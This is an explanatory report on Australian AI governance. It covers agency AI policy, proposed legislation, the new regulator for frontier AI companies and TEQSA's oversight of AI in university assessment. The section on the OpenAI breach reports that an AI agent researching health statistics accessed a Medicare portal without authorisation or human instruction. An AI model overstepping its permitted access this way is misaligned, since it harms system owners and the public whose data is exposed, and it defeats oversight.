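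The committee also wanted the annual survey of public servants to ask which AI tools staff use, how the tools affect particular decisions, and how well staff understand the risks. This would not need legislation. It would give the public evidence beyond what agencies report about themselves, and might reveal uses that executives don't know about.

A few months earlier, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI had recommended wider legislation. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) called for a dedicated Act to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the economy, the most ambitious option in the government's guardrails paper. The Act would define high risk by principles and list examples, including general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The principles would let regulators deal with new dangers without waiting for an amendment, while the list would give organisations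 some certainty. The Act's wording would determine whether it bound government departments, since Australian statutes do not always bind the government.

The best argument for legislation is that the government can change or abandon its own policy at any time, and the people affected by AI cannot enforce it. Under the policy, a welfare recipient has no right to see an impact assessment or to demand one. Parliament could create such rights, give an independent body the power to investigate, and bind corporate entities such as the National Disability Insurance Agency.

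### The case for existing law first

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, made the opposing case in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It argued that many of AI's harms are familiar ones produced in a new way, and that existing laws, such as those on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection, already cover them. It said regulators should review those laws for gaps and fill any they find with rules that apply to any technology, and that the government should write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. In its interim report, the commission urged the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until these reviews were complete.

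The commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the Australian economy over a decade, and warned that poorly designed regulation could reduce that benefit. Coalition senators on the Senate committee had similar concerns. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds accepted that governing AI was among the century's greatest policy challenges, but wanted a framework that protected security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

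In its April 2026 response to the Senate committee, the government again relied on existing law. It acknowledged that AI moves fast and "regulation must keep pace", but preferred to change particular laws as problems appeared. For its own agencies, it pointed to the planned technology-neutral framework on automated decisions. It is also considering giving people a right to request meaningful information about how a substantially automated decision was made.

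A good reason to regulate the decision instead of the technology is that an AI Act with the policy's definition of AI would not have covered Robodebt. People who receive an unlawful debt notice need the same remedy whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced the figure. A law that covered only AI might also encourage agencies to describe their systems as ordinary software.

But the economic argument is weaker for government than for business. The commission's estimate covers the whole economy and is little help in deciding whether a benefits agency should have to test a model before using it. Customers who distrust a bank's chatbot can change banks, but people have no alternative to the government for a tax assessment or disability claim. Agencies also have compulsory powers that companies lack. It is therefore consistent to be cautious about regulating business and still want firm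 legal duties for government.

An Act could also set the main duties and leave the forms and technical standards to the DTA. It could require agencies to assess any system that helps make significant decisions, publish a register of such systems and submit to independent audit. This would address much of the worry that technology changes too fast for legislation. The government's framework on automated decisions could become such an Act, but its plans so far don't settle who would enforce the safeguards and transparency requirements they describe.

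### The OpenAI breach and its consequences

In 2026 the debate turned towards the companies that make AI. In July the government set up the Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The office is to write the planned standards for data centres and AI training. Albanese and colleagues said the standards would require large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of connection costs. The office is separate from the DTA, and its announced tasks do not include supervising how departments use AI.

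An earlier incident, on 18 June, would change the agenda again. An OpenAI agent researching health statistics gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal linked to Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, White called it the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the breach by email on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

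The government was also slow to act. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages showed delays and worries in Canberra. The prime minister made the breach public in late September and ordered an investigation.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, though its later cooperation was constructive. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for deliberate attacks, but officials had not designed them for a novel event of this kind. Because nobody was sure how new the incident was, the government did not consider its wider implications early.

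An earlier cyber security audit, published in 2024 by the ANAO, the Auditor-General's office, reported that 82% of non-corporate entities rated themselves as having an incident response plan. The same audit examined Services Australia, which agreed to ten recommendations. According to the reviewers, however, the incident response plans anticipated a different kind of intruder.

The AI policy would not have prevented the breach because it governs AI that agencies use, whereas this AI belonged to a company and acted on an agency's system from outside. The breach would not count as an AI incident under the policy's definition. Protection against such breaches has to come from cyber security rules and from duties on AI developers. The PM&C reviewers therefore wanted agencies to retire old technology, limit the systems they expose to the internet and use AI more in their own defences.

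#### The proposed regulator

On 10 November the prime minister released the review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. They include considering compulsory reports from AI companies about misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents, and criminal penalties for egregious breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). On the same day he announced legislation to create a regulator for companies at the frontier of AI development. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that failed to comply.

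This is a large change from April, when the government stressed that its AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator. The breach gave ministers a concrete example of a gap in existing law, which was their condition for acting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, which is part of the change.

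#### The Joint Select Committee

Both Houses had set up that inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on 20 August, as the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues noted in *From patchwork to playbook* (2026). On 12 October, the committee sent the prime minister early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies and early access for Australian security agencies to new models that companies train in Australia.

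The committee's letter also asked the government to immediately review the protections on its own stores of data. The letter caused a dispute about the inquiry's independence. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and said one senator was worried about interference. An inquiry into government policy is less valuable if ministers can influence its advice, although the letter's criticism of government data security suggests that any vetting did not remove everything awkward for the government.

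The committee's final report followed in November, with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet. It supported an AI safety regulator and asked for a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Many of the other recommendations concern companies and employers, including payment for creators whose work trains AI models and earlier consultation with workers before an employer introduces AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* adds that the committee wants conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia.

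The proposal for a dedicated committee resembles one the public accounts committee made in March 2025. The earlier proposal dealt more specifically with government, since it would have given members of Parliament a say in the public service's own AI rules.

### Which measures would bind government?

The proposals are easy to confuse because ministers describe most of them as AI safety measures. The table shows how each proposal, as of 6 December 2026, would affect agencies' own use of AI.

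| Measure | Status | Effect on agencies' own use of AI | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Review Committee | Full operation planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Non-binding advice on high-risk uses | None directly |
| Framework for automated decisions | In development | Would bind agencies, with or without AI | None directly |
| AI standards from the Office of AI | Legislation expected in early 2027 | None announced | Would bind large data centres and AI training |
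| Safety regulator and mandatory safeguards | Announced on 10 November | None announced | Would bind frontier AI companies |
| Rapid review of the OpenAI breach | Government accepted all 18 recommendations | Concerns cyber security and incident response more than agencies' use of AI | Proposes incident reporting and penalties |
| Joint Select Committee's report | Recommendations only | Possible scrutiny by a new parliamentary committee | Proposes a regulator, copyright payments and training conditions |

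The company rules could still help departments. Independent evaluations of the most advanced models could provide some of the performance evidence that departments now have to secure by contract. With prompt notice of incidents, agencies would know when to suspend a tool. But a general safety evaluation cannot show whether a department uses a model lawfully or whether its staff check the output. Rules written for frontier companies may also not cover smaller suppliers that sell agencies tools for sorting applications or detecting fraud.

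Legal duties on agencies therefore depend mainly on the framework for automated decisions. The Australian Government included it in the AI safety priorities it announced in July, and Capital Brief reported that the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, would lead the work. The legal scholar Henry Fraser (2026) welcomed the "renewed energy" in AI governance that week. The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) reported that by late October, as agencies gave more staff access to AI, people were again raising fears of automated decisions and recalling Robodebt. The government has not yet introduced a bill on its own automated decisions, though it has given a date for its law on data centres and AI training.

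## What can the higher education regulator require of universities on AI?

TEQSA can enforce the Threshold Standards but not its own publications on AI. It lists these publications, from a guide for students in April 2023 to a paper on adaptive skills in June 2026, as resources "to support institutions, staff and students". A university could ignore all of them without breaking a rule, as long as it met the standards some other way.

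The education minister makes the Threshold Standards under the TEQSA Act 2011, using drafts from the Higher Education Standards Panel, an independent statutory body. The standards have to suit both a large research university and a small theology college. They contain no rules specific to AI, so TEQSA has to apply broad duties to a technology that barely featured in higher education when the current standards took effect in July 2021.

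### Which standards bear on AI?

TEQSA published a table in 2024 that matched the standards to questions about AI. TEQSA's *Artificial intelligence request for information* (2024) covers many topics, including student orientation and staff development, but five parts of the standards matter most.

| Part of the standards | What the provider must do | What this means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 Learning outcomes and assessment | Use assessment methods that can confirm that students have achieved the course's learning outcomes | The methods must still work when students have capable AI tools |
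| 5.2 Academic and research integrity | Have integrity policies, act to prevent foreseeable risks and guide students on misconduct | Staff and students need clear, consistent rules on permitted use |
| 5.3 Monitoring, review and improvement | Review courses regularly, including their assessment and any emerging risks | Course reviews should consider what AI can now do |
| 6.2 Corporate monitoring and accountability | Ensure that the governing body knows material risks are under control and the provider awards degrees legitimately | The university council must oversee the response to AI |
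| 6.3 Academic governance | Oversee teaching quality and integrity risks, and advise the governing body | The academic board must check whether new policies work |

Part 1.4 is the most demanding of these. It requires the university to have some reliable way of telling what each student has learned, though it doesn't ban students from using AI. If a course grades students mainly on essays written at home, and an AI tool can write a passing essay, the grade no longer confirms that a student can do what the degree certifies.

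Providers can no longer plausibly claim that AI cheating is not "foreseeable" under part 5.2. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and TEQSA was running webinars about it within three months.

None of these standards sets a measurable minimum, such as the share of a degree that a university must assess under supervision. This lets each discipline find its own solution, but TEQSA would have to rely on general wording to argue that a university had done too little. Most universities could respond by pointing to a policy, a committee and some changed assessments.

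### The amendments of July 2026

A parliamentary inquiry recommended in 2024 that the government update the standards for generative AI, and in February 2026 the standards panel consulted on doing so. The Higher Education Standards Panel's *Consultation on amendments to the Higher Education Standards Framework (Threshold Standards) 2021* (2026) proposed that governing bodies oversee the risks of "emerging technologies", a term chosen to cover more than generative AI. Academic boards would have to ensure a coherent approach to technologies that affect learning, assessment and research. The panel thought the existing standards broadly covered the basic risks, but wanted explicit wording to make institutions more alert to them. It also warned that overly prescriptive rules could limit innovation.

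The amendments published on 13 July 2026 introduced requirements on racism and university governance, and TEQSA's *Overview of changes* does not mention AI or emerging technologies. The most relevant change is a new section, 6.11, which makes governing bodies accountable for overseeing risk proactively and effectively and for evaluating how well their risk management works. This clearly includes AI risks, but a university council could conclude that it was managing risk well without discussing AI in any depth. Most universities must meet the new governance standards from 1 January 2027 and other providers from 1 July 2027.

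The panel's proposal may return, because legislation linked to the new Australian Tertiary Education Commission provided for a review of the standards at least every five years. But AI can change a lot in five years, and explicit wording would have given TEQSA a firmer basis for asking questions in the meantime.

### The 2024 request for information

TEQSA's most forceful step on AI so far has been to ask every higher education provider for an action plan. In March 2024 it wrote to all 203 providers that it would want a "detailed" and "credible" plan, as iTnews' *Australian higher education providers to be asked for GenAI action plans* reported. It formally requested the plans on 3 June, with answers due on 3 July. The plans had to address the risk that generative AI poses to award integrity, the assurance that degree holders have achieved what their degree certifies.

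TEQSA gave providers no template. Helen Gniel, who led its integrity unit, told the Digital Education Council, an international network of universities and companies, that her team wanted to see "all the colours of the rainbow". TEQSA did publish what it expected of a credible plan:

- it should cover all the provider's courses, locations and modes of delivery, and the needs of different students;
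- it should consider the requirements of professional accreditation bodies, such as those for nursing or engineering;
- it should contain practical actions with realistic timelines;
- the provider should be able to monitor the actions and assess whether they work;
- it should explain how the governing body and academic board oversee the risk;
- it should describe the arrangements, such as steering groups, that will keep the provider compliant in the long term.

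Providers did not have to carry out the whole plan by July. In its answers to common questions, TEQSA accepted that they would have to set priorities and that some could not secure all their assessments at once. But it offered small colleges no concessions or money, because it said they were already legally responsible for assuring their awards. It also let institutions use generative AI to write their plans, provided they remained accountable for the result.

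Providers had to respond to the request, because cooperating with such a review is a condition of registration. If a provider sent no plan or an inadequate one, TEQSA would first ask what was preventing it from doing better. If that failed, the regulator would consider a statutory demand for information or a compliance investigation.

TEQSA's *Gen AI strategies for Australian higher education* reports that every provider replied. Getting responses from about 200 institutions, many of them small, is a real achievement, and it meant that each had at least put its intentions in writing. The responses are weaker evidence that providers carried out those intentions. TEQSA said at the time that it had no date or project plan for reviewing progress, and its summary of the exercise gives the response rate but not the number of plans it found credible.

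The standards panel reported in February 2026 that institutions still "vary widely" in how they manage the risks of emerging technologies. Some variation is reasonable, since an online business course and a supervised surgical placement raise different problems, but the panel described differences in fundamentals, including how institutions protect academic integrity and whether they include these technologies in their risk management at all.

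#### The toolkit

TEQSA used the plans mainly as a source of ideas. On 28 November 2024 it published a 66-page toolkit with checklists and examples from 77 institutions, grouped into three dimensions:

- **Process** concerns how an institution organises its response, including leadership, governance and planning.
- **People** concerns the skills and support that staff and students need.
- **Practice** concerns changes to teaching and assessment themselves.

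Institutions can read the dimensions in any order, which suits a sector where colleges may have different gaps, such as a good strategy that lecturers don't know about, or inventive lecturers but no strategy. The examples are more useful than general principles because a small provider can copy an approach that a similar one has already tried. But the subtitle, *Emerging practice*, is apt, because an approach can be common, or look promising in an action plan, without anyone having shown that it assures learning.

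TEQSA has since published separate advice on research training and on reforming assessment.

### When does a failure to adapt become a breach?

In May 2025 TEQSA announced that it would move from a mainly educational approach to one led by regulation. According to the standards panel, this means TEQSA expects providers to be able to show how they monitor and manage the risks of generative AI. In a presentation that July, TEQSA (2025) said it planned to "increasingly embed judgements" about this in its regulatory processes, including registration. In *From Compass to Map*, Jason Lodge (2025), an education researcher at the University of Queensland who has co-written TEQSA's assessment papers, expected the transition to happen in 2026.

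The change affects what TEQSA looks for but not the legal test. Since mid-2023, TEQSA had asked providers to include information about AI risks when applying to renew their registration. A provider now needs evidence that its measures work, and a plan alone is unlikely to be enough.

TEQSA has not published exactly when slow progress becomes a breach. Under the standards, a single student cheating with AI or one badly designed exam probably does not put a university in breach. The case for a breach would be much stronger if a university knew that students could complete most of a degree with AI, had no other way to confirm what they had learned, and did not act for several years. Its assessment methods would then fail part 1.4, and its inaction would probably also breach its duties on integrity and risk.

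The long gap between full reviews is a weakness. Registration can last seven years, so a provider that renewed in early 2023 might not face another full review until 2030. TEQSA can investigate sooner but seldom does so formally. Norton (2026), a higher education analyst, notes in *TEQSA reform legislation* that TEQSA began only four compliance assessments in 2025–26. Norton also cites 88 preliminary assessments in 2023, which suggests that TEQSA settles most concerns before the formal stage.

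TEQSA does not appear to have penalised any provider for failing to adapt to AI. In September 2026 it imposed conditions on the Australian National University, but these concerned the university's governance.

TEQSA can also act without a new law by issuing a Statement of Regulatory Expectations to address a serious risk to compliance across the sector. It issued one on student complaints in October 2025, but its list of AI publications includes no such statement. A statement on AI would not be law, but it could set out what evidence TEQSA expects and by when, which would help universities as much as the regulator.

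### The November 2026 bill

Jason Clare, the education minister, has described TEQSA's current remedies as either a feather or a sledgehammer. If a provider breaches the standards, TEQSA can shorten or cancel its registration. Shortening it brings forward the next review but doesn't fix the problem, while cancelling a university's registration would harm thousands of students. TEQSA can seek fines or court orders only if a provider has breached a condition of its registration, and complying with the standards is not currently one of those conditions. TEQSA therefore usually has to investigate, impose a specific condition and wait for the provider to breach it before seeking a fine or court order.

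The Universities Accord (Strengthening Governance) Bill 2026, which the government introduced on Parliament's last sitting day of the year, would shorten this process. The table draws on Norton's analysis and Clare's (2026) *Address to TEQSA Conference 2026*.

| Subject | Present law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold Standards | A breach alone does not expose a provider to fines | Compliance becomes a condition of registration, so a breach can lead to fines |
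| Orders to fix a problem | TEQSA can impose a condition | TEQSA can also direct a provider to fix a breach within a reasonable time |
| Maximum penalties | Lower | More than A$2 million |
| Risks across the sector | Limited powers | Stronger powers to consider systemic risks |
| Course accreditation | Providers that cannot accredit their own courses must apply to renew accreditation | No renewal requirement |

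Suppose TEQSA found that a university assessed half of an accounting degree through unsupervised online quizzes that an AI tool could complete. Under the bill, TEQSA could direct the university to replace the quizzes by a certain date and seek a fine if it did not. This would suit the problem much better than shortening the university's registration. The university could appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which would consider whether the direction was justified as well as lawful.

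The bill would also end the requirement for smaller colleges to apply to renew their course accreditation. TEQSA had planned to consider AI when it accredited courses, so it would lose one regular opportunity to check whether a college's assessments still work. The change would save colleges a good deal of paperwork, but TEQSA would need to compensate by monitoring them in other ways.

The Australian Department of Education justified the bill's stronger powers by citing persistent poor governance, including inadequate responses to racism, and a law that had changed little in 15 years. AI was not the reason for the bill. The department plans to review the changes after five years. The bill is not yet law, and a Senate committee is taking submissions until 15 January 2027.

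#### The argument about autonomy

Universities Australia, which represents the universities, objected before the government introduced the bill. It warned that the changes risked turning a quality assurance body into an agency of "micromanagement" with the investigative methods of an integrity commission, according to Times Higher Education's *Beefed-up regulatory powers ‘undermine institutional autonomy’* (2026). It also complained that the government was rushing the process.

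Mary Russell, TEQSA's chief executive, rejected the charge of overreach. In Times Higher Education's *Australian universities ‘brought regulatory reform on themselves’* (2026), she argued that universities must fix their own problems and that regulations change only when people think things are not working. Times Higher Education's *Canberra backpedals on strengthened regulatory ‘tools’* (2026) reported that the bill's powers did not go as far as those the government had earlier proposed. Norton, who supports much of the bill, was relieved that it left out some "bad ideas for reform".

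Neither side was talking mainly about AI, but the worry about autonomy has some merit there. Historians and engineers know better than a regulator how to test students in their subjects, and an official who insisted on one method, such as supervised exams, could easily make courses worse. TEQSA should therefore direct universities to achieve a result and leave the method to them. Autonomy is a poor argument for leaving the result unchecked, because employers and patients rely on degrees and cannot test each graduate themselves.

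But larger fines will not clarify what the standards require. The first direction about AI could lead to a long dispute over the meaning of part 1.4 unless TEQSA or the minister explains what counts as adequate assurance.

### A voluntary framework for universities' use of AI

TEQSA's request concerned teaching, learning and assessment. Universities also use AI for administration, for example to answer student enquiries or predict who may drop out. Academics wrote the most detailed national guidance on this wider use, the *Australian Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Lodge, Bower and colleagues, 2025). The framework sets out seven principles, and the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success published it in December 2025.

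1. Human-centred education: AI should support teaching and mentoring, not replace them.
2. Inclusive implementation: all students should have access to AI tools, and those who cannot or will not use a particular tool should have a meaningful alternative.
3. Ethical decision-making: universities should explain how AI influences decisions about students and offer timely human review.
4. Indigenous knowledges: communities should keep control over how AI systems represent their knowledge.
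5. Ethical development and deployment: universities should assess possible harms before any significant use of AI and monitor its environmental effects.
6. Adaptive skills: students should learn to manage their own learning and judge information, which will last longer than skill at writing prompts.
7. Evidence-informed innovation: universities should base decisions on research and share their evaluations.

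The principles come with advice on governance, procurement and staff training. On procurement, Lodge and colleagues want universities to buy learning tools only if the tools demonstrably improve learning, and they do not count "engagement" as proof. Few vendors could easily meet that standard. Unusually for a guide to AI, Lodge and colleagues also concede that there may be some validity to the argument that generative AI has no place in education.

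The framework covers AI agents only briefly. Lodge and colleagues expect that many students will bring their own. They also treat "AI agents" as another name for automated decision-making systems, which conflates two problems. Students need a right of appeal when a program makes decisions about them, such as ranking applicants. That right doesn't help when an agent acts for a student by logging in to a course website and completing the quizzes. The framework leaves the second problem largely to TEQSA's papers on assessment.

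Lodge and colleagues link each principle to parts of the Threshold Standards and argue that universities that follow the framework will "simultaneously strengthen their compliance". This is plausible, since a university with an AI ethics committee and regular evaluations would have more evidence to show TEQSA. But some of the links are loose. For instance, the first principle cites part 3.1 for learning outcomes and assessment, although part 3.1 deals with course design and assessment is covered in part 1.4. Following the framework does not protect a university legally, because TEQSA judges compliance against the standards.

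Two TEQSA staff members gave feedback on the framework, and the standards panel cited it as an example of the sector taking active steps. The framework remains voluntary, and most of its advice is about what institutions "should consider". A student treated unfairly by a university's AI system could quote the third principle in a complaint, but would need the university's own rules, or privacy or discrimination law, to insist on a remedy.

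## How does the regulator advise universities to change assessment?

Universities have long assessed students on unsupervised work, such as essays, lab reports and take-home problems. A good essay was reasonable evidence that the student understood the subject, because getting someone else to write it usually took money or a willing friend. AI tools now produce a passing answer to many of these tasks within seconds, so the grade is no longer good evidence of what the student can do.

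TEQSA commissioned three papers on this problem and published them in November 2023, September 2025 and June 2026. Jason Lodge was the lead author of all three, working with academics from across the sector. Each paper carries a notice that its advice is not meant to be prescriptive.

### The principles of 2023

*Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Howard and colleagues, 2023) sets out two principles. The first is that assessment should equip students to take part ethically and actively in a society where AI is everywhere. The second is that trustworthy judgements about learning need several types of inclusive assessment suited to the context, because no single type of task can deal with every use of AI.

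The two principles can conflict, since one encourages students to work with AI and the other often requires evidence of what they can do without it. A university can satisfy both by planning assessment across the whole degree, so that students use AI freely in some tasks and not at all in others. The paper develops this idea in five propositions and illustrates each with invented examples.

| Assessment should emphasise | Example |
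|---|---|
| Appropriate, authentic engagement with AI | Marketing students write prompts for an AI tool, then give a class presentation on its legal and ethical pitfalls |
| A systemic approach across the program | A physiotherapy degree collects written tasks, observed clinical skills and placement reports in one portfolio |
| The process of learning | Physics students submit evidence of how they reached a result, including dead ends |
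| Students working appropriately with each other and AI | A journalism group explains which prompts it used and how it shaped the output |
| Security at meaningful points in the program | A science degree moves some exams from the first year to the final year |

The most persuasive example is a science degree that had exams in almost every first-year and second-year unit (a single subject, usually one semester long) but only take-home tasks in the third year, when the university certifies what students have achieved. Staff dropped some of the early exams and added one in a final-year unit for each major, which left the degree with fewer exams overall and better evidence of what students had achieved.

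The advice on process is now more dated. In 2023 Lodge and colleagues thought AI was "less able to simulate" parts of the learning process such as judgement and reflection. A student can now ask a model for a believable record of drafts, doubts and abandoned ideas, so a written account of the process needs checking as much as the essay does.

### The three pathways of 2025

In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) examined what universities were doing, drawing partly on the action plans that TEQSA had collected from every provider. They identified three possible responses to AI in any one task: staff can permit AI within set limits, design the task so that AI makes no difference to what it tests, or supervise students directly. They warned that allowing any use of AI in a task usually means allowing it for the whole task, because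 nobody can see where the student stopped using it.

Every pathway relies on some secure assessment, meaning assessment under conditions that make it credible that the work shows the student's own ability. Secure assessments can be exams, orals, in-class tasks or practical demonstrations. The pathways differ in where the university puts them.

On the program-wide pathway, teaching teams plan assessment for the whole degree and place several secure assessments at important stages. On the unit pathway, every unit has at least one secure task, and a student who fails that task cannot pass the unit. On the hybrid pathway, teaching teams coordinate assessment across selected groups of units, such as a major, and keep separate secure tasks elsewhere.

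| Pathway | Main advantages | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Program-wide | Fewer secure assessments; follows students' development; fits professional accreditation | High transition costs; continual coordination between teams; less freedom for students to choose units or transfer |
| Every unit | Quick to introduce; lecturers keep control of their units; easy to demonstrate to employers | Depends on dozens of separate tasks all being secure; heavy scheduling and supervision; may miss abilities that span several units |
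| Hybrid | Allows reform in stages; suits large degrees with many specialisations | Leaves gaps if the university secures the wrong parts; varied rules may confuse students; staff must learn both approaches |

Lodge and colleagues prefer the program-wide pathway, which they call the "most comprehensive and aligned response", but concede it has few successful examples in flexible degrees. It is easier in medicine or nursing, where most students take the same units in the same order, than in an arts degree with hundreds of possible combinations. They suggest the unit pathway could serve as an interim measure. But if the units fit together badly, graduates may not have met the aims of the degree even when every unit is secure.

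These are expert judgements, which the group reached through a two-day forum and further consultation. Nobody has yet tested the pathways against each other to see which gives the best evidence of learning or how much each costs.

Lodge and colleagues warn that AI misuse puts compliance with the Threshold Standards at risk under many traditional forms of assessment. The news site Future Campus presented the paper as a warning to slow universities in *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*, though the paper's text is milder than that headline.

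### A worked example: a degree of 24 units

Suppose a three-year degree has eight units a year, half in the student's major and half electives. The unit pathway's minimum of one secure assessment per unit comes from the 2025 paper. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Pathway | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Where the secure assessments fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | One in each unit |
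| Hybrid | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 | One in each of 12 electives, plus five shared across the major |
| Program-wide | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | At the end of each year, with half in the final year |

If 300 students take the degree and each secure assessment is a 20-minute oral, staff spend 2,400 hours examining them on the unit pathway, 1,700 on the hybrid and 800 on the program-wide pathway. The real saving would probably be smaller, because an assessment of a year's work takes longer than one of a single unit. If each program-wide oral lasted an hour, that pathway would also take 2,400 hours.

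The program-wide plan also leaves most units without a secure assessment. A student could use an AI tool to do the work for every elective, pass the eight secure assessments and graduate with mostly unverified grades. Whether this matters depends on what the degree is meant to certify. An employer hiring an engineer may care only about the final standard, but another university deciding whether to give credit for an elective needs to trust the grade for that elective.

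A leaked exam paper also does more damage on the program-wide pathway, where it compromises one of eight pieces of evidence, than on the unit pathway, where it compromises one of 24. But eight assessments are easier to protect well than 24, especially if the 24 depend on the skill of 24 different coordinators.

### What the 2026 paper adds

Secure assessment can show that a student has not learned enough, but it does little to help them learn. Lodge, de Barba and colleagues (2026) address learning itself in *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future*. They worry about "metacognitive laziness", a term from earlier research for students' tendency to stop monitoring their own thinking when AI makes a task feel easy. A fluent AI explanation can convince students that they understand something they could not explain themselves.

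They want universities to develop four "adaptive capabilities", all built on deep knowledge of a discipline:

- digital literacy, which includes understanding the limits and risks of AI;
- distributed cognition, or working well in a group that shares thinking between people and tools;
- hybrid metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking while using AI and deciding when to overrule it;
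- life-long learning, including the ability to notice gaps in one's knowledge and fill them.

These terms describe familiar teaching methods. Students remember more if they test themselves, return to a topic after a gap and attempt an answer before reading one. In one of the paper's examples, a first-year science program sets weekly quizzes on old and new material and requires students to propose a hypothesis before they see the explanation.

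Lodge and colleagues also want universities to collect evidence of how students work, such as revision histories and the sources they consult. They cite a 2023 study of writing based on several source texts, in which patterns of planning and re-reading helped predict the quality of the finished writing. But such patterns don't prove who did the thinking, and an AI agent can generate edits too. Lodge and colleagues accept that this evidence is not "foolproof" and that universities must keep using secure assessment for now. Detailed tracking could also become surveillance, so they want students to see and control their own data.

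A co-author admitted in *The missing piece of higher education's AI response*, on the blog needednowlt, that the sector may have concentrated on assessment partly because it was the more manageable problem. The 2026 paper gives universities a better account of what to teach, but it offers little help to those that have not yet secured their assessments.

### What universities are doing

The University of Sydney divides assessment into two "lanes", secure and open. In secure assessments staff supervise students and can control whether they use AI. In open assessments students may use it. Danny Liu helped develop the system and co-wrote the 2025 TEQSA paper. He argued in an ABC investigation that "academics are teachers, not police" (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). The university's new assessment framework was nearing the end of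 its first semester in late October 2025 (University of Sydney, 2025, *False flags and broken trust*).

One advantage of a division into two is that staff can enforce it. Some universities have used finer scales, and UNSW's *Never waste a good crisis* mentions models with six lanes. Under such a scale, a lecturer might allow AI for planning an essay but not for drafting it. The rule helps honest students understand what the lecturer expects, but nobody can check whether students follow it when they work at home. Ken Purnell, an education researcher at CQUniversity, likewise called outright bans "largely unenforceable" in Roberts (2026), *AI cheating isn’t breaking universities, but old-school assessment might*.

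The University of New England made the unit pathway its default but lets schools approve an alternative where a secure task in every unit would be unworkable or make little academic sense. Humanities, arts and social sciences adopted a program-wide approach, and most education courses also took an alternative. If whole disciplines need exceptions, a single rule is probably too inflexible for a whole university.

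Other universities moved later and faced more resistance. The Australian National University consulted staff in mid-2026 on three options. One would sort assessments into secure and insecure, and another would require students to declare which parts of their work involved AI. The University of Queensland introduced a secure assessment policy earlier that year, and students complained when some courses held face-to-face orals at night or on weekends. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed these accounts from The Guardian in *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026). Kris Ryan, a deputy vice-chancellor at Queensland, replied that the university had been working on its response since 2023 and that such reforms take time.

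#### When staff use AI to mark

Universities also have to decide how far staff may rely on AI. *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, by the researcher Biranchi Poudyal in Internet Policy Review, compares the rules at two universities. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review the output and remain responsible for the academic judgement. The University of Sydney prohibits AI-generated marks and grades in assessment that counts towards a student's result, but permits approved tools for feedback and for practice tasks.

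Sydney's rule is easier to apply because it depends on what the tool produces, whereas Melbourne's depends on markers reviewing each essay carefully, even when they are tired from marking many others. Human oversight in government agencies has the same weakness. Melbourne's approach could still make marking faster and more consistent for students if the university regularly compared AI-assisted grades with those of markers working alone.

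Poudyal points out that software updates can undermine either rule. For example, a university might approve a tool that drafts feedback, and a later update might add suggested grades that the lecturer confirms with a click. He recommends new academic approval whenever an update changes a tool's purpose, its influence on assessment or the point where a person intervenes.

### Can universities detect AI?

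TEQSA's expert papers advise universities not to depend on detecting AI use. In 2023 Lodge and colleagues wrote that reliable detection appeared almost impossible, and in 2025 Lodge and colleagues called detection with certainty "all but impossible". The papers recommend that universities invest mainly in redesigning assessment, but do not ask them to stop investigating misconduct.

When plagiarism software matches an essay to a published article, staff can compare the two. An AI detector only estimates how much the text resembles what a model would write, so the lecturer and student have no original to compare it with.

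Detectors also misclassify some groups' writing more often than others'. A study in *Patterns*, described in Internet Policy Review, tested seven detectors on English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Poudyal calls this a historical result that does not show how accurate current products are. It is still a reason for a university to test the version it uses on its own students' writing before acting on the scores.

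Even a low error rate can affect many students at a university. If students wrote 100,000 assignments without AI and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, 1,000 innocent students could face questions. The 1% rate is illustrative and isn't any vendor's actual figure.

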